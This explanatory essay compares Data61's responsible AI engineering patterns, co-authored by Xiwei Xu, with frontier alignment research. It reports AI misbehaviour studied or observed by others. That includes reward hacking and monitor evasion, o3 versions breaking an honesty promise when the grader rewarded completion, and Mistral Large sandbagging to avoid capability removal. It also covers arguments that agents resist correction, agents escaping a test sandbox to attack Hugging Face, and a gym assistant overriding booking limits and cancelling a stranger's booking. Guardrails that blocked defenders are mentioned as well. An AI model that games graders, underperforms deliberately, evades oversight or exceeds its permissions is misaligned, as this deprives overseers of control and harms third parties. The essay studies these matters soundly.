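# Xiwei Xu's responsible AI engineering and frontier AI alignment research

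## Who is Xiwei Xu, and what are the two kinds of research being compared?

Xiwei (Sherry) Xu is a software architect and principal research scientist at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Since about 2022, she and her colleagues have published catalogues of design patterns and architectures for building artificial intelligence (AI) systems responsibly, work they call responsible AI engineering. Alignment research is a separate field that studies how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers in both fields write about safe and trustworthy AI, but the Data61 engineers mostly treat the model as one component of a larger system, while alignment researchers mostly study the model itself.

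### From blockchain to agents

Software architects decide which parts a system should have, how the parts connect, and which compromises to accept between qualities such as speed, cost and privacy. Xu made her name by bringing these questions to blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep jointly without a central owner. Her best-known paper has the title "The Blockchain as a Software Connector". A connector, for an architect, is whatever lets the other parts of a system exchange data or coordinate, so the title places blockchain among ordinary design options, to be chosen or rejected on its merits. The biography on CSIRO's profile of Xu records two recent honours for this period: the Most Influential Paper Award of ICSA, the main IEEE conference on software architecture, in 2026, and a Test of Time Award in 2025 for work on business processes that run on a blockchain. (The awards list further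 down the same page puts each a year later.)

She currently studies systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and agents, which receive a goal, plan the steps and act through software tools. She also works on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question, and on context engineering, the design of what information a model receives while it works. The aim stated in the biography is "trustworthy, scalable, and human-centered AI systems", and neither alignment nor catastrophic risk is mentioned there.

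Xu's method has changed little across these subjects. In 2025, Xu was first author of a pattern collection for blockchain applications and a co-author of another for quantum AI systems. The responsible AI catalogue is part of this line of work.

### What a pattern is

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem in a given setting. N-version programming is an old example. To guard against faults in a critical program, engineers run several versions of it on the same calculation and compare the results. The pattern can be used in an aircraft or a bank, but somebody must build and run the extra versions.

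Liming Zhu, one of Xu's regular co-authors, writes in CEDA's *Connecting principles and practice* that people tend to present a "best practice" as good for everyone, whereas a pattern also records the solution's drawbacks and the circumstances in which it applies. A conventional pattern write-up therefore has fixed headings for context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. For responsible AI, the Data61 researchers added others, including who should use the pattern, whom it affects and which ethical principles it serves.

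### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on which Xu is the third of six authors, contains the longest argument for a catalogue of this kind. By then governments and companies had issued nearly a hundred sets of AI ethics principles. Australia's has eight: human, societal and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. A developer who reads that a system must respect human-centred values still does not know what to build. Researchers had also produced many algorithms, but mainly for the few principles that are easy to express mathematically, such as fairness and privacy. Lu and colleagues argue that there is a gap between the principles and the algorithms. Ethical problems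 can enter through the data, the ordinary software around the model or any step of development, and neither a principle nor an algorithm covers all of these.

To fill the gap, they reviewed existing work. They searched academic databases and the open web for material published up to 31 July 2022 and kept 205 academic items and 69 from industry and government. They wrote up recurring solutions as patterns. For example, several papers addressed privacy through federated learning, which trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their data in one place, so they added "federated learner" to the catalogue.

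The search's date and scope both matter for the comparison with alignment. It ended four months before ChatGPT was released, so the patterns come from a literature in which the typical AI system was a self-driving car or a loan-approval model. The search also excluded papers that dealt only with algorithm-level techniques. A paper on how to train a model to answer honestly would probably have been excluded for that reason, even if its subject was relevant.

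The patterns fall into three groups. Governance patterns are for regulators, managers and project teams, and include certification, ethics committees and independent oversight. Process patterns are for developers and follow the stages of a project from requirements to operation. Product patterns are parts that an architect can build into the system or into the infrastructure around it.

A principle can pass through all three. Suppose a company's ethics committee wants a chatbot to treat users fairly. The team turns that wish into a requirement with acceptance criteria, writes a test for it, and adds a component that keeps checking the system's outputs against the requirement after release. Lu and colleagues say that if a team cannot determine whether a system meets an ethical requirement, it should revise or remove the requirement. They concede that some principles, including human-centred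 values, are hard to check this way.

#### A governance pattern: the bill of materials

Most organisations assemble their AI systems from models, datasets and software that other companies supply, and a flaw in any of these becomes the buyer's problem. To build trust in this supply chain, CSIRO's *RAI Bill of Materials* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI) proposes a list of every component in a system. The list records at least each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies, along with who wrote the entry and when. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a component, the organisation can see at once whether it is exposed.

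Keeping the list current takes staff time, because AI systems change often and an outdated list is misleading. Its accuracy also depends on the tool that maintains it. A name and version number identify a model but don't show the buyer how it will behave, which matters more for a language model than for ordinary software. A related product pattern, the bill of materials registry, partly addresses this by attaching documents such as model cards, in which a developer reports on a model's origin and evaluation.

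#### A process pattern: the user story

Teams that develop software in short cycles often write requirements as user stories, which are brief statements of what a certain kind of user wants. The catalogue extends this practice to ethics, because a team that thinks only about business value may not notice an ethical concern until the system is finished. Developers answer a set of question cards about the principles, turn their answers into user stories, and add them to the same work list as other features.

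*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which Xu co-authored, gives the example of an Indigenous customer who wants the chatbot to answer in both English and an Indigenous language. The team rewrites this as a requirement that a tester can check: every response must come with several language options, including an Indigenous one. The team can then trace the requirement back to the people who asked for it and forward to the design, the code and the tests.

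CSIRO's *RAI User Story* acknowledges three weaknesses in the method: it scales badly to large projects, the writers' personal biases can affect the stories, and a team can fail to think of a concern. The last is hard to fix within the method, because each story starts with somebody who already has the concern.

#### A product pattern: the mode switcher

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* describes a control that turns a system's AI component on or off while the system runs, so that the user stays in charge of a system that makes decisions by itself. The architect can add a step in which a human expert approves or overrides a decision, a fallback that returns the system to its state before the decision, and a guard that lets the AI component operate only under conditions set in advance. In an emergency, the control works as a kill switch. The known uses are all vehicles: Tesla's driver assistance,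 Waymo's self-driving cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus that a staff member can switch to manual by braking.

The entry lists two drawbacks. Once the AI is off, performance depends on the quality of whatever takes over, and frequent switching may cause trouble in a system that must react almost instantly. The entry does not mention that a component might interfere with its own switch, a possibility that alignment researchers take seriously. CSIRO lists human-centred values, privacy protection and security, and contestability as the principles that the pattern serves, but not reliability and safety, which makes the switch chiefly a means of protecting the user's autonomy.

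### How many patterns there are, and how well they work

The size of the catalogue depends on the version. In the chatbot paper, from February 2023, Lu and colleagues give a total of 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products, although their table lists only 21 product patterns. The 2024 journal version gives no total, but its sections describe 55 patterns, with the same 24 for governance and 17 for process but only 14 for products. Lu, Zhu and colleagues had already collected those 14 in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022), again with Xu as third author. The seven that appear in the chatbot paper's table but have no section in the journal version are narrower tools, such as a fairness assessor, a component that adds random noise to data, and two kinds of explainer. They may be missing because algorithm-level work was excluded. CSIRO's online *Responsible AI Pattern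 Catalogue* has a separate heading for principle-specific patterns.

There is limited evidence that the patterns work. A "known use" is useful to an engineer because it shows that somebody has built the pattern, but it does not measure how much harm the pattern prevented. The chatbot paper, which has co-authors from the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, comes closer to a trial. It goes through six stages of building a financial chatbot, lists the risks at each and matches patterns to them. The exercise suggests that a team would find something relevant at every stage, but it does not show whether the finished chatbot would treat customers better than one built without the catalogue. In 2024, Lu and colleagues still described validation in industrial projects as a plan.

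The catalogue has nevertheless been adopted by Australia's National AI Centre and in the national framework for the assurance of AI in government, according to CSIRO's profile of Qinghua Lu, the catalogue's lead author.

### Who wrote what

Most of this work belongs to the Software Systems Research Group at Data61, which Lu heads. In *Software Systems Research Group*, Lu says the group has about 40 full-time scientists and engineers in five teams. The group is in regular contact with people who work on frontier models. It contributes to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Lu lists AI safety as one of her specialisms in her profile.

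Xu co-authored a good part of the group's work, usually as a middle author. Besides the catalogue, she co-wrote the 2023 book *Responsible AI* with Lu, Zhu and Jon Whittle. She is third of six authors on the group's reference architecture for agents, a template of the components an agent needs, and sixth of eight on its catalogue of agent design patterns, which Yue Liu led. She also co-authored AgentArcEval, a method for evaluating an agent's architecture. She is first author of "Everything is Context", a paper about context engineering.

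Three works used in the comparison with alignment are by Xu's colleagues, without her as a co-author. Md Shamsujjoha, Lu, Dehai Zhao and Zhu wrote the "Swiss cheese" paper on layers of guardrails, the components that check or block a model's inputs and outputs. Boming Xia, Lu, Zhu and Zhenchang Xing wrote a framework for evaluating AI systems, and other colleagues published an article on alignment in 2026. The first two have "AI safety" in their titles. The three works are therefore evidence of thinking about safety or alignment in the group, not of Xu's own views.

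### Alignment research

Developers shape a frontier model's behaviour through training rather than by writing rules. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on some measure, at first how accurately it predicts text and later how human raters or automatic tests judge its answers. This measure may not match what the developers want. If raters prefer confident answers, training rewards confidence even when the answers are wrong. Even a good measure covers only the situations that arise in training. A model that has learned to be helpful and one that has learned to please its graders can behave identically in training but differently when they are no longer graded.

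Interpretability researchers try to tell such models apart by studying their internal workings to learn what a model computes and why. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI on work that a supervisor cannot easily check alone, such as a long proof or a very large program. One approach is to have a second model point out errors, and another is to split the task into pieces that a person can judge. These researchers start close to the point where nobody yet has a reliable way to check the result, and where the catalogue's rule would have a team revise or drop the requirement.

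Research on catastrophic risk is about very large and possibly irreversible harm, including harm from deliberate misuse and from the loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers work out how such harm could happen, test whether particular models have the abilities and tendencies it would require, and propose conditions under which a developer should withhold a model.

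## What does each community take to be the central problem?

For the Data61 engineers, the central problem is that ethics principles are too abstract for people building systems, and that harm can come from any part of a system. Alignment researchers focus on an earlier stage, training. They worry that it can produce a model with aims nobody chose, and that the model's behaviour may not reveal them. The two groups therefore test different things and accept different kinds of evidence.

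### A model is one part of a system

The engineers make their case most plainly on evaluation. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object that most AI evaluation covers only the model. (Lu is a co-author, but Xu is not.) Their example is a self-parking car. Even if its model recognises objects perfectly, the car may still hit one, because safe parking also requires precise manoeuvring and obstacle avoidance. Similarly, a company that connects a language model to new tools or filters its output changes what the system can do without changing the model, so the original developer's test results may not hold for the finished product.

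Xia and colleagues define model evaluation as checking a model against set criteria or general benchmarks. They define system evaluation as checking the model together with the software, tools and safeguards around it, and assessing risks and longer-term effects on people and society. They are also concerned that the company that trains a model often evaluates it internally, without the deployers that will use it, and can miss problems that matter to the deployers' customers.

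The framework still includes model testing. For general-purpose models, this includes a search for unplanned and dangerous capabilities, partly through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But the framework defines a test case by its inputs, procedure and expected outcome, so a model that produces the expected outcome passes, whatever the reason. Xia and colleagues do not discuss a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

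### AgentArcEval

*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), on which Xu is the sixth of nine authors, applies the system view to agents. It presents a method for reviewing an agent's architecture, which means checking whether a design will deliver the qualities its owners want and what the trade-offs are. Software architects already had methods for this, most notably the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, which *AgentArcEval*'s last author, Rick Kazman, helped develop. Lu and colleagues examined 119 studies and concluded that none of the existing methods suited agents without changes.

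Lu and colleagues give several reasons. An agent breaks a broad goal into tasks while running, and may put together a different structure for every request. It settles some trade-offs itself, such as cost against convenience. It also changes with feedback, so last year's risk assessment may no longer apply. Its behaviour comes from the "opaque internals" of a foundation model instead of explicit rules. An alignment researcher might respond to this opacity by trying to see inside the model, whereas Lu and colleagues set limits around it, monitor it and repeat the review.

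Reviewers first establish what the agent is for, which regulations and standards apply, which qualities and limits follow from them, and how the current design works. They then write scenarios for the required qualities and rank them by importance, risk and relevance to the agent's goals. They analyse the design against the scenarios, note risks and trade-offs, and recommend changes. When the agent is in use, the team watches for new risks and revises the scenarios, which starts the analysis again.

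Every scenario has six parts. In one from the paper's case study of a tax assistant, a tax professional (the source) asks about capital gains tax on the sale of a rental property (the stimulus) during tax season (the environment). The question goes to the components that search for rules and write answers (the artefact), which must find the latest rules and give a correct recommendation (the response). At least 95% of responses and 95% of references should be correct (the response measure).

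Lu and colleagues give a general scenario for each of eleven quality attributes: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability. In the safety scenario, an event occurs that could make the agent act in an unintended or harmful way, and a user, an outside system or an internal monitor notices possible unsafe behaviour. The agent detects the threat and triggers predefined safety mechanisms. It might refuse an unsafe goal, halt an operation, switch to a fallback, isolate a faulty component or alert a human. The measures are how many threats the agent detects, what percentage of unsafe events it avoids, how often people have to intervene and how long it takes to deal with a threat.

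So the agent has to catch its own unsafe behaviour. "Agent" here means the whole system, so a separate component can do the detecting. But the scenario names only two affected parts, the component that prepares the user's prompt and the one that carries out the plan. It leaves out the model and the planning component, so it fits a harmful request or a broken tool better than a harmful plan. The percentage of unsafe events avoided is also a weak measure, because nobody can calculate it without knowing about the events that went unnoticed.

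A scenario had to pass two checks to enter the catalogue. The situation must have occurred in a real deployment of an agent, and it must fit the six-part form, so that somebody can verify the outcome objectively. These conditions are sensible for a working engineer, because a team knows what triggered a past failure and which parts it affected, and can recreate it to see whether a new design copes better. But the first check also excludes every harm that has not happened yet, however serious. This matters little for most failures, because the first occurrence is survivable and can be added to the catalogue afterwards, but it is a poor rule for an irreversible catastrophe. Lu and colleagues call the eleven scenarios a baseline and expect teams to add others, so a team could write a scenario for an unprecedented harm, though the catalogue would have no example of one to work from.

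### The Luna tax copilot

The tax assistant is Luna, which Empathetic AI makes for Australian tax professionals. Two of the paper's authors work for the company. Luna used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its references from the Australian Taxation Office's legal database.

The reviewers and Luna's team chose seven attributes they considered directly relevant to the tool's risks and priorities: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, transparency, observability, contestability and privacy. They did not choose safety, security, fairness or availability. Leaving out safety is defensible for a tool that advises professionals, since its most likely harm is a wrong recommendation, which accuracy covers. Leaving out security is harder to defend because the system handles clients' tax data. The first requirement the reviewers took from Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard was also to protect AI systems.

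The review found that the old design had nothing to support adaptability, efficiency or observability, so the reviewers added a memory for user feedback, a check for earlier answers to similar questions, and logging across all components. To improve accuracy, they decided to index each question on a tax ruling's web page separately, because whole pages contained too much irrelevant text. The team collected new rulings weekly instead of daily to save money.

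The case study's figures of 95% accuracy, 99% of sensitive data filtered, and every contested answer resolved within 48 hours are all targets. Lu and colleagues report no measurements of Luna before or after the changes. The case study is therefore decent evidence that the method helps reviewers find gaps in a design, but it doesn't show whether the tax advice improved.

The review treats GPT-4o as a component with a version number. Luna's answers are supposed to state that version, so that anyone investigating an error can tell whether it came from the model or from something else, such as the prompt or the retrieved documents. Empathetic AI did not train the model and had no control over what it learned.

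### Aims that nobody intended

Alignment researchers study what the model learned. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a way to score highly without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that the obvious remedy, adding a monitor and penalising the cheating it detects, can also teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

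In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks how to control an advanced AI's motivations well enough to prevent rogue behaviour even where it could succeed. He treats limits on an AI's options as a separate subject. Most responses in the AgentArcEval safety scenario, such as halting an operation or isolating a component, are limits of that kind.

A model's motivation is hard to define, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure part of it. The researchers are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for misalignment. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model behaves like a well-aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers changed what the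 model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy they reversed the preferences. None of the documents described a model acting on these preferences, since the copies might then have simply imitated it. The researchers subtracted the rate at which the second copy used the first style from the rate at which the first copy did. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (They report most of the coding results in log-odds, because a plain percentage has little room to move when a model already uses a style nearly always or nearly never.)

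The conflict between grader and users is essential because when the documents in early experiments described only one party's preference, the models guessed that others would share it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and adopted it, concluding that the leadership would want to comply. To check the final method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

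They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed little.

The most striking result comes from a test in which the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% when they said that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read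 any documents, so the drop to 9% shows how much its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

These were unreleased versions without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The upward trend varied between evaluations, but it is still strong evidence that ordinary training for capability can produce an aim no developer asked for. More training on varied tasks may not remove that aim, because a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences scores well on the new tasks too.

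Researchers have begun to work out when to expect this. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because learning what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a trick for one kind is useless on the next. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on real models.

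### Why the stakes rise with capability

A weak model that games its grader writes bad code, but one that can find security flaws, run for days and direct other agents can do much more damage with the same aim. Alignment researchers therefore give special attention to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This has never happened, so researchers study what could contribute to it, such as a model's ability to evade oversight, copy itself to other computers or resist shutdown. A finding about one of these abilities does not establish that loss of control is likely. But because the research is meant to prevent loss of control, researchers cannot wait for a case from a real deployment, which the AgentArcEval catalogue requires.

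Engineers in older industries also plan for accidents they have never seen, and they do it more strictly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds show whether a harm is possible but often not how likely it is, which depends on the setting and on who might misuse the model. Their criticism fits well with the Data61 view. It doesn't solve the alignment researchers' difficulty, though, because nobody has billions of hours of experience with the latest models from which to calculate a probability.

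### Is safety a property of a model?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the engineers' side of this argument further and denied that safety is a property of a model at all. Their view has considerable merit when the danger is misuse. The same working attack code can help a company test its own defences or help a thief break in, and the model may be unable to distinguish between the two requests.

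It is less convincing for reward-seeking. In the honesty test, both copies of the late o3 version had the same task, tools and supervisor, so a diagram of the system would have been identical for both. Only the training documents differed, and the rate of broken promises went from 9% to 87%. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, because a model may think about graders in coding tasks and not in casual conversation. This partly supports the engineers' view, since the deployer decides which inputs a model will receive. The result supports the conclusion that some causes of harm are in the model, and that a review that treats the model as a sealed component will not find them. This conclusion is narrower than "safety is in the model".

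### Liming Zhu on the alignment problem

Xu's regular co-author Liming Zhu addresses alignment directly in a CSIRO article of 17 August 2026, *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality*. The article gives his own view and does not mention Xu. Zhu compares AI agents to the genies of old stories, who grant a wish in a way the wisher never imagined. He writes that researchers foresaw the problem as early as 1960 and that recent incidents have made it "both real and urgent".

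The most serious of these incidents happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Agents working on test problems broke out of their testing environment, reached the internet, inferred that another company, Hugging Face, might hold the solutions, and attacked its systems. Zhu calls this specification gaming, meaning that the agents pursued the measurable objective in a way that defeated its purpose. In his account, they took access and resources as a means to the goal, not because they wanted power.

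In Zhu's second, much smaller case, an Australian asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant discovered that the booking software did not enforce its own restrictions, and booked further ahead than the gym allowed. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled somebody else's reservation. Zhu doubts that adding rules against such behaviour will be enough, because nobody can foresee every route a capable agent might find, and an agent also has to understand when a rule applies.

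Two more incidents show how an agent or a safeguard can misjudge its situation. In cybersecurity evaluations at Anthropic, the instructions described a simulation, but the agents had access to real systems by mistake. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and continued its attack. When Hugging Face staff tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

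Zhu concludes that alignment depends on context and authority. He asks how much judgement a developer should build into the model, how much should come from a separate supervisory system, and who should control that system. He suggests basing the supervisor on Scientist AI, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that pursues no goals of its own and only estimates what is true and what an action might lead to. An agent would have to explain its plan before acting. Zhu argues that foreseeing every bad plan is hard, but that a person or another AI can easily see what is wrong with a plan that includes cancelling a stranger's booking.

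The supervisor can also be wrong, so alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy". CSIRO envisages combining AI supervisors with software rules, cyber-security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps, and is working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on part of the problem. Zhu wants people to compare evidence from several sources instead of trusting any one of them.

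Zhu accepts the alignment researchers' problem but still answers it as an engineer, looking for the solution in the system around the model and describing no method for changing what the model learns. That leaves his supervisor vulnerable to the problem in the o3 experiments, because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in a deployed system as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking agent would have reason to write whatever plan its supervisor is likely to approve. Zhu insists on several independent checks, which is a reasonable defence as long as the same deception doesn't get past all of them.

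Zhu's question about control goes beyond the reward-seeking study. Højmark and colleagues count a model as aligned if it does what its users or developers intend, and in their experiments the developer is OpenAI's leadership. Zhu argues that organisations and countries may need to govern the supervisory systems themselves rather than leave them to an overseas provider. Even if a model followed its American developer's wishes perfectly, an Australian agency would still have to decide who should govern the systems supervising it.

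## Do the agent papers mean what alignment researchers mean by the same words?

In the agent papers Xu co-authored, "instrumental goals", "alignment" and "debate" mostly do not mean what they mean in alignment research. For the Data61 engineers, an instrumental goal is a step in a plan, alignment is a good fit with what somebody asked for, and debate is a way for several agents to settle on an answer. Alignment researchers use these words to discuss agents whose aims may differ from their users' or whose work is hard to check.

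### How an agent makes a plan

*Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 57 studies of agents and combines the recurring parts into a reference architecture. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 patterns based on the same review and further examples from industry.

Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a two-day workshop. The agent first has to turn the request into a usable goal. With a "passive goal creator", it works from what the user types and from stored material such as earlier conversations. A "proactive goal creator" also captures the user's surroundings, for example through screen recordings or gestures, which can help users with disabilities. Liu and colleagues want it to notify users when it captures this information.

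The agent then prompts its foundation model for a plan. A single-path plan is one sequence of steps, such as finding a venue, inviting speakers and opening registration. A multi-path plan offers options at each step, and the later steps depend on the user's choices, such as a university room rather than a hotel. The agent can request the whole plan in one query or query the model at every step, which costs more but allows corrections.

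Before the agent acts, the plan can be reviewed by the agent itself, another agent or a person. The engineers call this reflection. To carry out the plan, the agent may work with other agents, which can vote on a decision, divide the work by role, or debate until they agree.

Lu and colleagues tested the architecture by mapping it onto two existing agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. This suggests that the architecture can describe real agents, but it does not show that agents built from it plan better or behave more safely.

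### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues in order to achieve something else, such as booking a venue to hold a workshop. Liu and colleagues use the term in this ordinary sense. They write that people can give feedback on instrumental goals, revise the plan and correct intermediate results while the agent works. They worry that a user's request may be vague, or that a small error in one step may cause errors in the steps that depend on it.

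The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) further claimed that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and stops others from changing its aims.

The two uses of "goal" are compatible, since Bostrom's goals are a special case of the ordinary kind. The main difference is that agents in the Data61 papers accept correction as a routine input. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a capable agent has a reason to avoid correction, because it may no longer reach its original goal once corrected. The aim of avoiding correction need not appear in the plan that the user reviews.

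Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) use "instrumental goal" in this second sense in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The researchers told the model Mistral Large to do its best on school maths problems, but also showed it a developer's note saying that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 5% on arithmetic, and would remove its knowledge of the subject. The model solved only about two-thirds of 30 problems, and in one wrong answer it reasoned that being correct might jeopardise its deployment. When the researchers added random noise to the model's internal numbers, which normally makes a model worse, two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

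The model wrote down its reason for that wrong answer, so a person reviewing its reasoning would have caught it. The effect also disappeared when the researchers deleted a remark in the instructions that the model's answers were being monitored. The experiment is evidence that a model can treat staying in use as a means to something else in a setting built to encourage this, but it is little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary work.

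### Alignment

Liu and colleagues use "alignment" in three ways. Multi-path planning and human review provide alignment with a user's preferences by letting the user choose among options or comment on the plan. A component that rewrites prompts from a template provides "goal alignment", meaning the request and response fit the stated goal. Guardrails provide "standard alignment", or conformity with an organisation's policies, ethical standards and the law. An architect can add any of these mechanisms to a finished model and check the result against something a user has said or an organisation has written.

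*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) calls alignment "a training-time problem" because it is hard to repair a model's incentives afterwards. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee alignment in the three Data61 senses, or vice versa. A model could satisfy all three Data61 senses merely because it expects approval from whatever is grading it, and a model with exactly the aims its developer intended could break a local privacy law that nobody had told it about.

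Roytburg and Miller (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that researchers in AI ethics also ask whose values and interests the objective represents. Matching a user's preference does not answer that question. For example, the gym assistant in Zhu's article was serving its user's preference when it cancelled a stranger's booking.

### Can the reviewer judge the plan?

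Liu and colleagues recommend reflection largely because foundation models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. In self-reflection, the agent retraces its reasoning, looks for mistakes and revises the plan. They concede that this depends on how well the agent can assess its own work. If it does so badly, cross-reflection sends its plan and reasoning to another agent that specialises in reviewing, and the exchange can continue until the reviewer confirms the plan. In human reflection, a user or an expert comments on the plan until they are ready to approve it.

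Cross-reflection therefore brings in a reviewer that is better at reviewing. Scalable oversight, by contrast, is for cases where the reviewer is weaker than the system it reviews, such as when a company has only last year's model to supervise this year's.

Liu and colleagues list drawbacks of human reflection, including ambiguous feedback, users with a skewed view of the world and the cost of repeated exchanges. The list does not include a reviewer approving a bad plan because the flaw is too hard to see. This omission hardly matters when the agent is planning a workshop, since anyone can tell that a room for 20 people will not hold 200. It matters much more if the agent proposes to rewrite a bank's security software, because sending the plan to an expert helps only if some expert can judge it.

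Irving and colleagues describe the problem as a series of increasingly hard tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. On harder ones, they cannot do the work but can recognise a good result. On still harder ones, they need help to find flaws in a result, and eventually help to judge whether an alleged flaw is real. The researchers propose debate as a way to extend this help as far as possible.

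### Two procedures called debate

In the Data61 pattern, several agents receive the same question and each drafts an answer. They exchange drafts, comment on them and revise. They stop after a fixed number of rounds or when they reach a consensus.

Liu and colleagues' sources for this pattern include *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Debate raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 67% for one copy to 82%, whereas a majority vote among copies reached only 69%. On school maths problems, one copy scored 77%, a vote 81% and debate 85%. Exchanging reasoning evidently improved accuracy beyond what voting achieved. In some cases, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. But the copies were rather "agreeable", and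 prompts that made them more stubborn led to better final answers.

Irving and colleagues propose a procedure in which two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Lu and colleagues also connect debate with game theory, but their agents finish by agreeing. The purpose also differs, because Irving and colleagues want to train models on the judge's verdicts, and a trained model can then answer questions without holding a debate.

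Their central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a judge could settle questions far beyond its own ability. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to an enormous number. The first debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For a number with *n* binary digits, about *n* rounds reduce the dispute to one number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

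The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge can do only calculations whose running time grows moderately, or polynomially, with the size of the question. Such a judge can settle the problems in a class called NP by checking one proposed answer without help. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Real debaters are not perfect, and human judges make mistakes that a fixed calculation would not.

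### When both models make the same mistake

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595 gems, including 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. One copy of the model first answers 225 and the other answers 595. The first copy then changes its answer to 560 and finally to 595.

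Suppose instead that both copies double the diamonds when they should double the rubies. Both get 350 emeralds and a total of 665. If the agents stop as soon as they agree, they can return 665 immediately. If they have to complete a fixed number of rounds, each looks at the question again and may notice the mistake, but the other's matching answer makes 665 look confirmed.

Debaters in the zero-sum game are also allowed to open with the same answer. But only one of them can win, so each has a reason to look for a flaw in it. If one points out that the question doubles the rubies, a judge who is able and willing to check can reread the question, multiply 140 by two and reject 665. If neither debater notices the error, the judge has to solve the problem alone.

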